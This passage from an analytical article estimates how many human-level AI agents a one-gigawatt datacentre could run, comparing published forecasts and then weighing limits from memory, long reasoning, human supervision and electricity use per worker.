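Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers, with a range of 400,000 to 300 million. It calculated that the 480,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI used to run models could produce 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day, and it estimated about 20 trillion from ChatGPT's message count. It settled on 19 trillion and combined its two conversions from tokens to workers to get 7 million. At 1.4 kW per chip, that is about 10 million workers per gigawatt.

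Dividing the same computing power by 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times as many. The gap is mostly because GPT-5 needs far less computation per token than Carlsmith's estimate implies for the brain. At 8.4 tokens a second, the speed of human thought, GPT-5 would use 1 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

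*Counting AGIs*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, asks how many copies of the first human-level AI its developer could run on the chips that trained it. For 2030 it assumes a run of 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP over 100 days, which takes 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At full speed and 1.4 kW per H100, that is 31 GW of chips. The study's methods give very different answers:

- With GPT-3's ratio of training computation to computation per token, the chips run 7,800 to 90,000 copies.
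- At 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, they run 22 million.
- If a token costs no more to produce than it did with GPT-4, they run 6.1 billion.

The lowest answer, 7,800, is out of date because it keeps GPT-3's ratio, which assumes that every later model trains on the same number of tokens, about 300 billion. Llama trained on over 50 times as many, which would raise the answer to about 430,000. The highest answer assumes that a model with 9,000 times GPT-4's training computation would need no more computation to run. That could happen only if better methods offset all the growth in the model's size.

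The study also cites Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, who estimated that GPT-4's training chips could run 300,000 copies of the model at 10 tokens a second. He assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, so the number of copies would grow tenfold with each generation. GPT-5 didn't follow that pattern, since its training took only about three times as much computation as GPT-4's.

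Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2024 of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected the clusters of about 2027 to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His geniuses are well above the level of a typical skilled person. A one-gigawatt site can't yet run millions of copies at the higher speeds in his range. On the newest racks, a gigawatt runs millions of agents at 37 words a second, about six times as fast as people think. At 160 tokens a second, or 19 times the speed of thought, the Vera Rubin test with five requests used about 24 kW per copy with cooling, so a gigawatt would run only about 40,000 copies.

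Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that by the end of 2027 the leading company would use 6% of its computing power to run a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The company would use about 10 GW in total, so the copies would draw some 600 MW and do the thinking of 50 million people, or about 80 million per gigawatt. Dean assumed large gains in algorithms and mostly specialised chips, and warned that this estimate depends heavily on the scenario's fast progress.

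The table applies each estimate to a one-gigawatt site. The first three rows use 1.4 kW per H100-equivalent, and Dean's row uses his own power figures.

| Estimate | Human-speed workers per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| *Counting AGIs*, brain figure | 700,000 |
| *Counting AGIs*, flat cost per token | 200 million |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 | 10 million |
| Dean, end of 2027 | 80 million |
| Kimi K3 on Vera Rubin, METR conversion | 4.5–45 million |

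The two rows based on real models agree fairly well, partly because both use METR's token counts.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the whole industry could run, by multiplying the number of chips that the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 would allow by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, the same hardware would run 1.9 billion agents. That is 11 to 58 times as many as with frontier models, a larger difference than any plausible one between two one-gigawatt sites.

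There may not be enough customers willing to pay for so many agents. Li and Bye calculated that if only a fifth of that computing power earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. By comparison, continued fivefold growth would take the leading developers' revenue to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

The number of agents at work in one company is much smaller. Anthropic reported in 2026 that about 30,000 were running at once on its main internal platform. They would draw 3.6 MW at 120 W each, or 45 MW at 1.5 kW. Even the higher figure is under 4% of New Carlisle's capacity.

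The number of copies may not be limited to what one site or one company can run. In a comment on *Counting AGIs*, Byrnes argued that a company with human-level AI could outbid every other customer for computing power, so copies would soon run on most of the world's chips. Another reader replied that existing contracts would slow this down. At 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, the figure Byrnes prefers, 15 million H100-equivalents would run 150 million copies.

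### Memory, long reasoning and supervision

The site may run out of memory long before it runs out of processing capacity. Its 700,000 H100s have a total of 57 million gigabytes of fast memory. If an agent well into a long task needs 20 gigabytes, the site can hold at most 2.9 million agents, and fewer once the model's weights are stored.

Tests that use different amounts of context therefore give very different estimates of how many agents a site could run. Epoch AI's index of chip performance assumes 262,000 tokens per agent, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. NVIDIA reports that AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that counts agents per megawatt, uses an average of about 27,000.

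New chips are easing the shortage. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew almost twice as fast as its 8-bit computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

A worker that learned on the job by changing its own weights would need its own copy of the model, and so much more memory. At four chips and 6.7 kW for each copy of a model like Mistral Large 4, a gigawatt would run 150,000 workers. Cannell's estimate for a brain implies an even tighter limit. Without batching, each agent would have to read about 10^14 bytes a second from memory. Epoch AI put the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped from 2022 to 2025 at about 7 × 10^19 bytes a second, enough for 700,000 such agents worldwide.

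The site would also hold fewer workers if the first human-level systems have to reason at length to reach that level, as they may. *Counting AGIs* allows for models that need up to 10,000 times as many tokens as a person. At 1,000 times as many, the estimate of 150 million workers based on human thinking speed would fall to 150,000. METR's tests imply a ratio of only 3 to 33 for GPT-5, but that is for tasks it could already do.

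Such a penalty might not last. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and at that rate a thousandfold penalty would disappear in under three years. But electricity use may fall more slowly than prices, because companies can also lower prices by cutting their margins and buying cheaper chips.

Supervision could be the tightest limit. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If every ten agents needed one person to check their work, 8.3 million agents would need 830,000 supervisors. At 150 square feet each, the supervisors would need the floor space of 46 Empire State Buildings, compared with one and a quarter for the datacentre at Abilene's density.

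Better models would need less checking. With one supervisor for every hundred agents, the offices would shrink to fewer than five Empire State Buildings. But agents that need no checking would still have to divide up a job and combine the results. Epoch AI argues that this could hold back progress even with millions of automated researchers, so ten million agents may achieve much less than ten million times what one does.

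### Electricity per worker

Under the METR conversion, an agent writing 50 tokens a second takes between 4.4 and 44 hours to do one person's working day. The table compares the electricity it uses in that time with the energy used to support a human worker for each working day, including energy used on nights and weekends. The office figure assumes 150 square feet at the Empire State Building's 3 watts per square foot. The food figure is the power that American farms, factories, shops and kitchens use to feed one person, roughly 1.5 kW.

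| Energy for one working day | kWh |
|---|---|
| Agent on Vera Rubin, 120 W | 0.5–5 |
| Agent on GB300, 1.5 kW | 7–67 |
| Energy in the food a person eats | 3.4 |
| Share of an office building | 15 |
| Producing, delivering and cooking the food | 50 |

An agent on the newest racks uses about as much energy as the worker's body and much less than the office. On the older racks, at the cautious figure, an agent could use more than the body and the office together. Training adds little energy per copy if enough copies share it. Grok 4's training run used about 490 GWh. Divided among 8.3 million copies, that is 59 kWh each, which a 120 W agent uses in 20 days.

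The comparison favours the agent in several ways. People eat whether or not they have a job, so replacing a worker saves no food energy. It saves office energy only if the office closes or someone else uses the space. Most of the energy used to produce food comes from fuel rather than electricity, and a gas power station burns about two kilowatt-hours of gas for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, so a fair comparison would roughly double the agent's figures. The table also leaves out the energy used to make the chips.

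A site running at full power uses the same amount of electricity however many workers it holds, so low use per worker doesn't make the total low. If agents become more efficient, the owner is likely to run more of them on the same gigawatt.
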